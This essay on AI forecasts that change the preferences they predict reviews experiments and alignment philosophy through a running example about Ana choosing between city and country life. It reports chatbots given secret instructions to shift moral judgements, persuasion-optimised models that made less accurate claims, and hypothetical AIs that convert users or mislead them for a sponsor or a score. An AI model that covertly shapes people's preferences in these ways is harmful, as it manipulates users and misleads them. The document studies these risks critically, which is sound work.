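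Researchers disagree about whether people follow polls or react against them. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found that voters were more likely to support a party after learning that it was gaining, and found no underdog effect. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, found that some people follow the leader and others support the underdog, based on three studies with 1,424 participants. People who knew little about politics were more likely to follow the leader, and people concerned about fairness were more likely to help the party behind. If the two groups are about the same size, their reactions cancel out, which may be why studies of whole electorates get different results. The slope for the population can therefore be near zero even if it is positive for some voters and negative for others.

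In real elections, knowing the result can also change who votes. Until a reform in France, people in some overseas territories voted after exit polls from the mainland had revealed the result. Rebecca Morton and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, estimated that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. They also found more votes for the winner. If supporters of the losing side stay home, the winner's share rises even though nobody's preference has changed.

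### Predicted ratings

Streaming services and online shops regularly show people predicted ratings, which are forecasts of their own preferences. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of altering such predictions. In one experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes so that a standard recommendation algorithm could learn their taste. They then read more jokes, each with a predicted rating on a five-star scale. The researchers had raised or lowered most of these predictions by up to 1.5 stars.

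| Change to the algorithm's prediction | Average rating people gave, relative to the original prediction |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| None | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | +0.07 |
| +1.0 | +0.28 |
| +1.5 | +0.53 |

On average, each extra star in the prediction added 0.35 stars to the rating. The steepest step in the table, from no change to +0.5, has a slope of 0.54. The two columns are equal at only one point, about 0.2 stars below the original prediction, so only one forecast would have been correct for the average reader of these jokes.

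Even this may overstate how far the predictions changed what people liked. In another experiment, viewers watched an episode of a situation comedy and were told that a recommender system expected them to give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. Those told before watching gave average ratings of 2.78 with the low prediction and 3.48 with the high one. Those told afterwards, just before rating the episode, gave 2.88 and 3.43, a similar difference. A prediction they heard after the episode can't have changed how much they enjoyed watching it. The researchers concluded that the prediction probably affects people as they decide on a rating, so it may change the rating they report more than the preference behind it.

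The effect also depended on trust. When the researchers described the system as an early prototype with tentative predictions, the difference between the two groups shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. Cosley, Lam and colleagues had already found in *Is seeing believing?* (2003) that people shift their ratings towards the prediction they see, whether or not it is accurate, but can also detect a system that manipulates its predictions. In later experiments, which Emory Business describes in *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game*, Bockstedt and co-authors found much less bias when people saw a graphic such as a thumbs-up instead of a precise number.

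*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people trust a system more when it has been right. Thirty listeners heard ten-second excerpts from songs they had already rated. Before each excerpt, one of three "recommendation systems" predicted whether they would like it. The experimenters controlled the predictions so that the systems were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Listeners trusted the more accurate systems more, and the difference appeared within the first ten songs.

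A prediction of dislike lowered the rating of a song the listener liked by 0.78 points on a 1-to-9 scale, and a prediction of liking raised the rating of a disliked song by 0.55. Changing the forecast therefore moved ratings by less than a tenth of the scale. Predictions of dislike had a slightly larger effect when they came from the accurate system, but predictions of liking did not. This is limited evidence that a forecaster gains influence as its record improves, which would make the reaction function steeper over time.

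All these experiments measured immediate reactions, and Krueger and colleagues used a simulated news site. In a longer field experiment, *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned real users of the social media platform X to a chronological feed or one chosen by an algorithm for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The feed also changed what news people saw, so some of the shift may have been in their beliefs rather than their preferences.

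### A music market with false rankings

A forecast can have a larger effect if each person's response becomes part of the forecast the next person sees. For *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built an online market where 14,341 people could listen to and download songs they didn't know. Some participants saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and others didn't. The researchers ran eight separate copies of the market with visible download counts, and all counts started at zero.

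The same songs did well in some copies and badly in others. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could have almost any result. When the researchers made popularity more prominent, successes became larger and harder to predict.

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts then tested whether songs falsely shown as popular would become popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they let a ranking of 48 songs develop and then inverted it, so that the most downloaded song swapped counts with the least downloaded, the second with the second to last, and so on. Later participants saw these false counts, which rose with each real download. The experiment had 12,207 participants in all.

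Most songs that the researchers had moved up the popularity ranking attracted more downloads than they otherwise would have, and most that they had moved down attracted fewer. But the very best songs gradually recovered, so the inverted ranking as a whole didn't last. People also downloaded fewer songs in total when the ranking was false.

The recovery matters because if an experiment ends too early, researchers can't tell a second stable outcome from a slow return to the first. If the slope at the only fixed point were 0.95, about half of any disturbance would remain after 13 rounds, and an observer who stopped there might conclude that the false ranking was permanent. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) describes how a return could happen. Many people choose the popular option, but enough choose the better one to make it a little more popular, which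 gives the next people more reason to choose it.

Downloads are also behaviour. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme et al., 2012) reanalysed data from the 2006 market and found that popularity influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. The download counts seem to have directed people's attention without changing their taste. That could still affect preferences in the long run, because people have to hear a song before they can come to love it.

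### Predictions of a person's own decisions

Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, showed people an AI's prediction of a choice they were about to make. Each of 754 participants had 200 points, worth £2, and decided how many to give to a stranger. The AI, trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions, used facts such as age, income and religiosity to predict which of three ranges a person's gift would fall in. It was right about 62% of the time on earlier data. One group saw its predictions, such as "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points."

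People who saw no prediction gave away 35.8% of their points on average, and people who saw one gave away 31.5%. Those who saw a prediction didn't stray significantly further outside the predicted range, so most of the change happened within it. In a further analysis, people who dislike having their freedom restricted gave amounts that were further below the range after seeing a prediction, by about 3.8 percentage points.

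The predictions themselves may not have caused the drop. Some participants learned that a human expert had found the AI unhelpful and had decided not to show them its prediction. They gave 29.1%, even less than the people who saw a prediction. Being the subject of an AI's prediction, or learning that somebody has withheld it, may therefore lower generosity whatever the AI predicts. This would lower the whole reaction function without making it steeper. *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026) reports a similar kind of effect, in which advice from a computerized agent made future delays feel longer and people made more impatient financial choices.

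Gorny and colleagues always showed people the AI's real prediction, which was honest but means the experiment can't show how the same person would have responded to a different one. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concerns decisions about which patients should receive a donated kidney. The researchers gave participants random assessments of their own decision-making that seemed to come from an AI, and found some evidence that these influenced later judgements.

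People may also react against such predictions, as contrary Ana does. Gorny and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which people repeatedly chose the more attractive of two card designs. The experimenters then told them that a personality test had predicted their next choices. People who believed the test was moderately or highly accurate chose against its predictions more often than people who believed it was inaccurate. This differs from the song results, where people trusted an accurate system more and moved towards its predictions, perhaps because a prediction about a song resembles advice, while a prediction from a personality test can feel like a challenge to prove it wrong.

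An AI can also influence a decision by adding an option. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues with AI-generated future selves, one group also met a future self on a third path that combined the person's interests. UCLA Anderson Review gives the example of someone torn between medicine and engineering who meets a professor of bioengineering. The decision scientist Simon van Baal warned in Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* that a new option might draw on people's deeper desires but might also manipulate them into a bad choice, since companies can lure customers to worse products by making the products look new.

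### Conversations that set out to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested moral judgements, which people may hold more firmly than their taste in jokes. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong, aged 23 on average, rated how immoral eight actions were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the actions, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. For the other four, a different chatbot discussed neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

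| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Both kinds of persuasion had a statistically significant effect, immediately and two weeks later. According to the paper's abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings just after the conversation and at the follow-up did not differ significantly. Judgements about how severely to punish the person changed less consistently.

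The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, so persuasion isn't the only possible explanation for the result. Someone who gives an unusually high rating once will probably give a lower one next time, even without persuasion. The averages for the neutral conversations can't rule this out, because high and low first ratings would drift in opposite directions and cancel. Teng and colleagues report that a separate analysis ruled it out. Thinking about an action for five minutes might also make people more moderate, whatever the chatbot argues. The neutral conversations don't test this, since they were about something else.

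Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, because someone could notice a chatbot arguing for leniency and still like it just as much.

Much larger experiments confirm that conversations with AI can change political attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. A model optimised for persuasion raised people's agreement with its position by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Roughly two-fifths of the effect of AI conversations remained after a month. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so part of the change probably came from false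 beliefs.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues measured voters' preferences between candidates. Before the 2024 American election, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. An AI may also influence people without arguing openly. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues, even when the researchers had warned those people about the bias.

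### Whether the influence is strong enough

When researchers varied a forecast and measured people's responses, the average slopes were well below 1: about 0.14 for polls, 0.35 for jokes, and 0.54 at the steepest step between two predictions. With slopes like these, only one forecast is correct. The separate copies of the music market reached different outcomes, but they involved long chains of people influencing one another, and they don't show whether the differences would have lasted. None of these experiments demonstrates several fixed points in one person's preferences.

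They don't rule them out for Ana, either. The experiments with polls, jokes and songs measured responses within minutes, and none gave people a forecast of what they would want years later and then waited to see what happened. Over five years, a small initial effect could grow, if one weekend in the country leads to another and Ana makes friends there, or it could fade. To measure her reaction function, researchers would have to give random forecasts to thousands of people making similar decisions and follow them for years. Most of the forecasts would be false, which would make the experiment hard to justify.

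The persuasion experiments suggest another way that several different forecasts could each be correct. An AI usually explains its forecasts, and if it tells Ana that she will probably prefer the country, its explanation will mostly consist of reasons to like the country. Suppose that the number itself has no effect on her, but that a good explanation can move her chance of preferring the country by 16 points in either direction, the size of the optimised model's effect on political attitudes. Her baseline is 40%, so the AI could forecast 56% and explain the attractions of village life, or forecast 24% and explain what she would miss about the city, and either forecast would be correct. If only two-fifths of the effect lasted, the correct forecasts would be about 46% and 34%.

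## Which fixed point a forecaster of preferences should aim for

Suppose Ana is as suggestible as her formula implies, so forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would all come true. A forecaster of grain prices with a similar choice could ask which price would leave farmers and buyers best off, because the forecast doesn't change what they want. Ana's AI can't do this so easily, because its forecast helps form the values she will later use to judge the result. She will probably be glad of her preference whether she comes to love the country or stays attached to the city.

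The table gives invented ratings, out of 10, of the two ways her life could go.

| Who is judging | Ana becomes a city-lover | Ana becomes a country-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Ana today | 10 | 6 |
| Ana in five years, as a city-lover | 7 | 4 |
| Ana in five years, as a country-lover | 5 | 9 |

Ana today would much rather stay a city-lover. In five years, either version of her will prefer the life she has, but the country-lover will be more satisfied (9 versus 7). Perhaps Ana today underestimates how tired she will get of the city's noise.

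If q is the chance that Ana comes to love the country, the value she expects today is 10(1 − q) + 6q, or 10 − 4q. The average rating she will later give her own life is 7(1 − q) + 9q, or 7 + 2q.

| Announcement | Chance of loving the country | Expected value to Ana today | Later Ana's average rating of her own life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| None | 40% | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
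| 0.8 | 80% | 6.8 | 8.6 |

The AI should announce 0.2 judged by Ana's current values and 0.8 judged by her later values. If it may announce a forecast only when that beats silence by both sets of values, it can't announce any of the three forecasts, because anything that raises q makes the outcome worse by her current values and better by her later ones.

Surveying users wouldn't settle the question either, because about 80% of them would support whichever forecast the company had announced. If a thousand people in Ana's position hear 0.2, about 800 of them will be city-lovers in five years and will think 0.2 was the right forecast to give. If they hear 0.8 instead, about 800 will be country-lovers and will think 0.8 was right.

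We can't use the shoe shopper's preferred personal equilibrium to choose for Ana either, because her values change. The last column of the table also assumes that a country-lover's 9 means more satisfaction than a city-lover's 7, but country-lovers might just give higher ratings for the same satisfaction.

### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues studied the general form of this problem. They took the standard model of an AI that acts step by step to collect reward, and let the person's reward function (the rule by which the person rates what happens) change in response to the AI's actions. The same person can then rate the same event differently at different times. Ana's situation is what they call normatively ambiguous, meaning that no way of acting is best by every reward function the person might come to have.

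In their main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this now, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The first exposure scores -100 by his original values, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. An AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose ratings the AI should maximise. The last column shows how each one applies to Ana.

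| Notion | Whose ratings count | What the AI would tell Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Whoever she is at each moment | 0.8, if most of the years that count come after she changes |
| Final reward | Ana at the end | 0.8 |
| Initial reward | Ana today | 0.2 |
| Natural shifts | The people she might have become without the AI | 0.2, by a narrow margin |
| Constrained real-time reward | Whoever she is at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Nothing, or something that leaves her chance at 40% |
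| Myopic reward | Ana today, looking only one step ahead | Whatever she would most like to hear |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | It depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Nothing |

Without a forecast, Ana has a 60% chance of being a city-lover and a 40% chance of being a country-lover. Weighting the ratings of these two possible Anas by those chances gives 6.2 for life as a city-lover and 6.0 for life as a country-lover, so the natural shifts rule favours the city only narrowly. If her chance of being a country-lover were 45%, the rule would favour the country.

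Developers already use versions of these rules, often without meaning to choose between people's present and future selves. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to real-time reward. The usual method of training chatbots on human feedback is more like final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them.

They find that every notion either permits influence that seems wrong or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. Even initial reward, which ignores the person's later preferences, can lead an AI to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it.

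ParetoUD is their most cautious proposal. It permits a plan only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the permitted plans, the AI picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This guarantees that the AI leaves no version of the person worse off. But doing nothing is always permitted, while a single objection blocks any other plan, and the more a person could change, the more versions of them might object. Bob's AI isn't allowed to act at all. Ana's isn't allowed to announce a forecast, because the future city-lover would object to 0.8 and the future country-lover to 0.2.

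The rule also protects whatever would have happened anyway. If Ana's baseline were 80%, the AI would have to disregard the city-lover's objections, since it could satisfy her only by making the country-lover worse off. The rule would protect any other baseline from 0 to 100% in the same way.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. They point out that the same influence can seem desirable when a different story is told with the same numbers. Ana's ratings could be identical whether her two possible futures were staying in mourning and recovering from grief, or staying solvent and becoming a keen gambler. Many people would want the AI to help her recover from grief, even if she now felt that recovery would be disloyal, but would want it to leave her alone in the gambling case.

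### Limiting the influence instead of avoiding it

Kanwal and Tran reply to this work that a rule that inaction always satisfies will often recommend inaction. They consider influence on preferences natural and expected, so they want to govern it rather than prevent it. They would let an AI try to improve a person's well-being over time, but only within certain limits.

One limit is on how much and how fast the AI changes a preference compared with a baseline. Announcing 0.2 moves Ana's chance of preferring the country by 20 percentage points, announcing 0.8 moves it by 40, and announcing 0.5 moves it by only 10. A limit of 30 points would rule out 0.8, and a limit of 15 would leave only 0.5. But Kanwal and Tran don't think the baseline always has to be the absence of help, and they suggest comparing an AI that teaches to a human tutor. If Ana would otherwise have asked a friend who loves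 village life, and that conversation would have given her a 60% chance of preferring the country, then announcing 0.8 would be a smaller change from the baseline than announcing 0.2.

They also require that the person not be too dissatisfied at the end of the period with how things went. This leaves the final judgment to the later self, so forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 would both satisfy most of the people who heard them.

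Another limit is that the AI must not make a person's beliefs less accurate if their preferences depend on those beliefs. If Ana hears "80%" and concludes that she was always likely to love the country, the AI has given her a false belief about herself, even though the forecast will come true. To stay within this limit, the AI would have to tell her that its forecast is part of the reason she is likely to love it.

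An AI also shouldn't bring a person's wants, goals, identity and values into conflict with one another. For example, Ana might come to love quiet weekends but still see herself as the friend who is always around. The less certain the AI is about what someone wants, the more it should help them keep their options open. Announcing a forecast of 0.5 doesn't ensure this, because a person can have even odds of two futures and little control over either.

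These limits would exclude some bad forecasts, but they don't determine a single forecast for Ana. Kanwal and Tran leave open how large each limit should be and which baseline to use. They acknowledge that somebody still has to decide which changes in preferences count as improvements.

### Where Ana was already heading

The AI could avoid deciding which life is better by announcing 0.2 because re-forecasting from Ana's baseline leads there. Ana would probably have stayed a city-lover anyway, and the forecast would only make that more likely.

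But Ana hears only the final announcement, which halves her chance of coming to love the country. If the aim is to respect the baseline, 0.5 is a better choice because it is the correct forecast closest to 0.4. Its instability hardly matters for a single announcement. So repeatedly updating the forecast, starting from the baseline, doesn't always lead to the correct forecast closest to it.

It is also unclear why the baseline should have this role. What Ana would come to want without the AI depends on rents, advertisements and which of her friends have children first, and none of these is meant to serve her interests. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their natural-shifts rule, under which an AI does not try to help people do better than they would have done alone.

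### What Ana wants now

A better argument for 0.2 is that the AI is supposed to work for the Ana who is asking today, and she is the only Ana who exists. It would be strange for an assistant to act against her wishes on behalf of a future Ana who will exist only if it does so.

The danger is that the person gets stuck with their current preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, although the user would otherwise have come to question them.

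*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how this could slow people down. Each person in the model has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of the person's values. At every step, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values, and the assistant pulls those values a fraction α of the way back towards the estimate. The person also learns from circumstances, which keep changing. If we leave out chance and social influence and suppose that circumstances change at a steady rate, these rules imply that the person's values lag behind circumstances by 1 + α/λ times as much as they would without an assistant. When α and λ are equal, the lag doubles. The person may not notice, because people in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them, and the two can fall behind together.

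The model assumes that each situation has a best set of values, which is what is in dispute in Ana's case, so we can't use it to decide whether she ought to change. It still gives us a reason to worry about an assistant that serves only the preferences she had when she first used it.

It is also unclear how much weight Ana's present ratings deserve. In the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach us something we couldn't have known without having them, and that some also change what we care about most. Becoming a parent can do both. A person can't work out the value of such an experience beforehand by imagining it, and even if they could, they would be judging it by values that the experience may replace. Ana can learn something about country life by visiting a village, but she can't try out being someone who loves it, so her rating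 of 6 may be little more than a guess.

One reply is to ask people who have already changed. An AI might know how thousands of former city-lovers rate their lives, and could tell Ana that they average 9. This addresses her ignorance but not the change in her values. She would know how satisfied she would be as a country-lover, but she may still not want to become one.

Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover who they will become. Ana now rates life as a country-lover 4 points lower than life as a city-lover, so the discovery would change her mind only if she valued it at more than 4 points. Some people may value discovery that much, but Ana would still be deciding by her present values.

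Another reply is that Ana's deepest values won't change. She has always wanted a happy life, and city and country are just two ways to get one. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) discusses this as the "Unchanging Utility Solution". It works well for tastes. But Ana now values her friends for their own sake, not as a source of happiness, so the reply is less convincing if she would come to care less about them.

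Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, asks how anyone could change their own values on purpose. If the new values follow from the old ones, the person hasn't really changed, but if they don't, it is hard to see the change as the person's own work. Callard answers that people can aspire to a value they only partly understand, as a student might take a music class because she suspects there is more in the music than she can hear yet. An AI forecasting Ana's preferences could therefore look for signs that she already hopes to become someone who can enjoy quiet. If she does, a forecast of 0.8 would help her make a change she already wants, but if she has never thought about it, the AI would be starting that change for her.

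### What Ana will be glad of

The case for 0.8 is that later Ana will have to live with the result and will know much more about it than Ana does today. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed a similar test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options, such as listing the healthy food first on a menu. Under their test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers would afterwards judge themselves better off.

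*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains an objection that Paul and Sunstein later raised. Suppose a government nudges a man to adopt a child when he would rather not. He adopts, comes to love the child, and is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, but only because it changed the values he uses to judge it.

Being glad afterwards can even be a bad reason to act. In an example that Pettigrew adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, a woman called Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. She should wait, even though she would be glad afterwards if she didn't, because she would love the child she had and wouldn't wish for a different one.

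The same weakness is more serious when a forecaster can choose among many future selves. An AI that aims for the highest later rating will search for the version of Ana who is easiest to please. If some third forecast would turn her into a person who rated any life at 10, the AI would choose that forecast over forecasting either the city or the country.

Pettigrew shows that requiring approval both before and after isn't enough. Someone rates life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. After adopting, they would rate the two at 12 and 8. They favour adopting both before and after, but adopting takes them from a life they would value at 120 to one they value at 12. Announcing 0.2 to Ana also passes the test, because she wants it beforehand and 80% of those who hear it become city-lovers and are glad. But it has a mild version of the same fault, since it lowers later Ana's average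 rating of her own life from 7.8 to 7.4.

### Giving each self some weight

Pettigrew came to the subject while spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. He proposes that a person making such a choice should act on behalf of all their selves, much as a government acts for citizens who disagree. They should value each outcome by a weighted average of the ratings from the selves who live through it.

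The man in his example who would be glad to have adopted now rates life without children at 12 and life as a parent at 8, but would rate life as a parent at 128 once he had a child. If his present self gets three-quarters of the weight, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. Not adopting is worth 12, because his values would stay the same. So the nudge may be legitimate after all. With the same weights, adopting is worth 99 and not adopting is worth 120 for the person who would go from 120 to 12, so nudging that person to adopt is not legitimate.

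If Ana today gets a weight of w and later Ana gets the rest, then

life as a city-lover: 10w + 7(1 − w) = 7 + 3w

life as a country-lover: 6w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 3w.

When w is one-third, every forecast is worth 8, and so is making no forecast. If Ana today gets more weight than that, as she does under equal weights, the AI should announce 0.2. If she gets less, it should announce 0.8.

Pettigrew thinks people have some freedom in setting these weights but ought to give every self some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent. They may owe more to a self whom the decision will affect especially strongly, or to a past self who made sacrifices for them. They may give less to a future self they don't recognise themselves in. Suppose Ana weights her selves by how long each will live with the result, which is five years for today's Ana and forty for later Ana. Then w is one-ninth and the answer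 is 0.8. If she doesn't recognise herself in the later Ana, who loves the country, w may be three-quarters and the answer is 0.2.

Ana may also change her weights as she changes. Pettigrew's test therefore requires her weighted values to favour a nudge both before and after it. If she always gives three-quarters of the weight to her self at the time, her weighted values favour the city by 9.25 to 6.75 today, but the country by 8.25 to 7.75 in five years. Neither forecast passes, so the AI again makes no forecast. One of them would pass only if her weight for today's self were on the same side of one-third at both times.

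This approach at least shows what the disagreement is about, by replacing a vague conflict between selves with a single number that Ana could think about. But the answer also depends on treating ratings from different selves as comparable. If country-lovers rate everything two points higher, their 9 is really a 7, and 0.2 is best whenever today's Ana gets any weight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that averaging over a person's moments ignores what makes them one person.

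In practice, though, Ana has probably never set any weights. Pettigrew would then allow a nudge only with strong evidence of how she would set them if she thought about it. Without that evidence, he thinks a government that nudged her would be abusing its power by shaping its citizens' ends, and he suggests the same may be true of any actor with great power over a person's life. An AI that advises millions of people about their futures would plausibly be such an actor.

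### What Ana would want on reflection

Perhaps both versions of Ana are mistaken, and the AI should aim for what she would want if she knew more and had thought it through. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a target of this kind for AI systems in general, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition".

This works when the disagreement comes from a mistake. If Ana prefers the city only because she believes that village buses stop at six, when they run until midnight, the AI should go by what she would prefer if she knew the timetable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a target where people change by learning or reasoning. They don't think this target covers a genuine change of values, because then the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. Someone who loves the city and someone who loves the country can know all the same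 facts about buses, noise and friendship and still disagree.

Reflection may also have more than one end point. Suppose Ana took a year off to decide. If she started by rereading letters from her friends, she might conclude that friendship matters most to her, whereas if she started with a month alone in a cottage, she might conclude that solitude does. Either conclusion might affect how she interpreted everything she learned afterwards, so she could end the year with the same information in both cases but different values. Her reflection would then have two basins, as her reaction function does, and whoever planned the year would be choosing between them.

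Asking the reflective Anas doesn't help, since each will probably approve of the process that produced her. Ana today could choose the process, but she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about where to live. And if the right process is the one she would choose after reflecting, she needs a process for that reflection too. A longer or more powerful reflection might end with someone whose reasons Ana today couldn't follow, and she could fairly ask why that person should decide for her.

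Reflection is still useful, because different ways of reflecting will probably agree on a good deal. It is hard to imagine one that would lead Ana to endorse a lonely life in debt, so the AI could reject a fixed point that led to one without knowing which way of reflecting was best. Reflection is least likely to give a single answer when the choice is between the fixed points at 0.2 and 0.8, where both lives are good.

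### Avoiding harm, or saying nothing

Choosing the forecast with the least predicted harm is attractive because people with different values often agree about what is harmful. All three Anas would presumably agree that it is bad to lose friends and get nothing in return. After a forecast of 0.8, one person in five remains a city-lover, and some of them will have let friendships lapse to prepare for a life they turn out not to want. After a forecast of 0.2, one in five comes to love the country after settling more deeply into the city. These people can still move, but those who let friendships lapse may not get their friends back. An AI that tried to avoid losses that are hard to reverse would therefore announce 0.2.

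That is a reasonable way to break a tie, but it favours what people already have, because that is what they can lose. An AI that always reasoned like this would discourage most people from emigrating, changing careers or having children. Writing the criterion down so that people can audit it wouldn't remove the bias.

The remaining option is to announce nothing. Silence leaves Ana's future to her, and it is the only option that none of her possible selves could object to under the unanimity rule. But it leaves her question unanswered, and by either standard one of the forecasts would have been better. Silence may also have effects, as withheld predictions seemed to in the experiment by Gorny and colleagues. Ana could also ask another assistant, as with the counterfactual oracle.

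The AI could also announce about 41%, which would leave her chance at its baseline of 40%. This forecast isn't quite a fixed point, but its error of about one percentage point is too small for her to notice. The AI would satisfy the constrained notion of alignment without refusing to answer. The drawback, as with silence, is that this treats the baseline as the right place for her to be.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would agree on, instead of trying to satisfy some version of a person's preferences. A good human adviser would probably start by asking Ana what she hopes for and how much she trusts her present tastes, and by describing both lives. Ana could then set her own weights before she heard any forecast. The conversation might itself influence her, but she would at least know what she was deciding.

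It might also make the decision less important. If it halved her response to forecasts, as an explanation of the choice might, the only correct forecast would again be about 0.387. Ana today would value the result at 8.45, compared with 8.4 under silence, and later Ana's average would be 7.77 instead of 7.8. She would give up the larger gain that either 0.2 or 0.8 offered one of her selves, but the other self would lose almost nothing.

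## Whether choosing among fixed points is manipulation

Whether an AI manipulates Ana is a separate question from which forecast would be best for her, because it could manipulate her into a life she ends up enjoying, or advise her fairly and she could still end up disappointed. Suppose four AIs give her different answers for different reasons.

| AI | What it tells Ana | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 20% | A published rule makes it re-forecast from her baseline until the forecast stops changing |
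| Sponsored | 80% | A firm that sells country cottages pays for it |
| Score-maximising | 4% | This forecast has the lowest expected Brier loss |
| Explaining | 20%, 50% and 80% would each have come true if she had heard only that number | Its developers want her to know that there is a choice |

Only the explaining AI mentions that other forecasts would have come true. The forecasts of 20% and 80% are accurate, but the forecast of 4% isn't, because about 12% of people who hear it come to prefer the country.

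### What philosophers count as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. None of the four AIs pressures Ana, so the first two groups matter more here.

The usual example of bypassing reason is a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without noticing why, although real ones probably don't work this way. Ana, by contrast, hears a forecast, thinks about it and decides to book a weekend in a village. If manipulation had to bypass her reasoning completely, none of the four AIs would be manipulating her, but neither would a friend who guilt-tripped her. If any non-rational influence counted, dressing up for a job interview would be manipulation.

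The philosopher Massimo Renzo avoids both extremes by arguing that manipulators use a person's ability to reason while intentionally interfering with it. The sponsored AI fits this description well. Ana hears 80%, sensibly infers that people like her tend to thrive in the country, and starts looking at villages. She doesn't know that a forecast of 20% would have been just as accurate and would have given her a reason to stay.

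Trickery includes causing false beliefs and, on some definitions, misplaced emotions or attention. The score-maximising AI tricks Ana by telling her 4% when it calculates about 12%. The sponsored AI tells her a true number, but true statements can also mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who keeps a traveller off a plane by mentioning recent crashes. Ana will probably assume her chance was already 80%, although it was 40% before the AI answered.

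She could make the same mistake with the rule-based AI, whose 20% is half her baseline. Many definitions wouldn't count this as manipulation, because nobody was trying to mislead her, but Michael Klenk's might. He defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator disregards whether the method shows people any reasons for what they end up doing or feeling. The rule stops at 20% because the arithmetic stops there, regardless of Ana's reasons for liking either place, so its developers could be careless in this sense even if they were impartial.

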